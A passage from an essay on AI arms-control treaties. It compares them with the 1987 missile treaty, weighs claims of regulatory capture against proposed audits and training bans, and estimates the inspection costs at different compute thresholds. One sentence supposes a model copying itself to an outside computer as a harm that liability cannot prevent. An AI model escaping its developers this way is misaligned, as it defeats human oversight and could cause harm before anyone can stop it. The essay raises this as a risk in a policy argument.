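The 1987 treaty removed a whole class of missiles at a tense time, which refutes the claim that arms control between enemies must fail. It does not show that cheating is harmless, and Trachtenberg could reply that the agreements survived because Washington put up with the violations. The comparison with AI also supports him in one respect, because a forbidden model might change the balance of power, and its owner could have it within a month. The Soviet Union dealt with its violations only in 1989, years after they began, but the United States could wait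 because one radar did not change that balance.

But the law-abiding state doesn't have to rely on its rival's honesty. Without an agreement, the rival could train the same model legally, and other states would have no declarations to compare with their intelligence and no right to ask questions. A treaty leaves the law-abiding state worse off only if it loses more by restraining itself than it gains from slowing its rival and getting earlier warning. It can limit that risk by insisting on a right to suspend its obligations as soon as the global body finds a serious breach or cannot rule one out.

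### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Another objection is that the companies asking for rules are the ones that can afford to comply. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside laboratories, and government power to block training or release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

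Sacks also suggested an alternative in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down without asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks that product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. New EU rules will make software makers strictly liable for defective products from 9 December, so Europe will soon provide some evidence of whether liability disciplines developers.

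Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without exposing their secrets to inspectors, but it is a poor substitute for a red line. A court awards damages after somebody has been harmed, and a model that copies itself to an outside computer may harm nobody until it is too late to stop it. No company could pay for a very large disaster. Customers' lawsuits would also do little to deter a government from running a secret programme.

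The point about fixed costs is stronger, though how strong depends on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. The computing for a year of embedded evaluation, estimated earlier at almost $17 million, would add about 12% to the budget of a company that does one such run a year. Start-ups that cannot afford such a run would not be inspected. At 10²² operations, where monitoring would begin in MIRI's draft agreement, the computing costs only about $14,000. Even a short form and a week's delay would be a serious burden on a project of that size, and an inspection would cost far more than the work.

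Raising the threshold would spare small developers but leave some risks uncovered. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Negotiators could charge inspection fees in proportion to the computing power used, as suggested earlier, and let small developers file simple declarations for free. They should also keep the leading companies from setting the limits, since a firm that has just finished a large run has an obvious interest in banning further ones.
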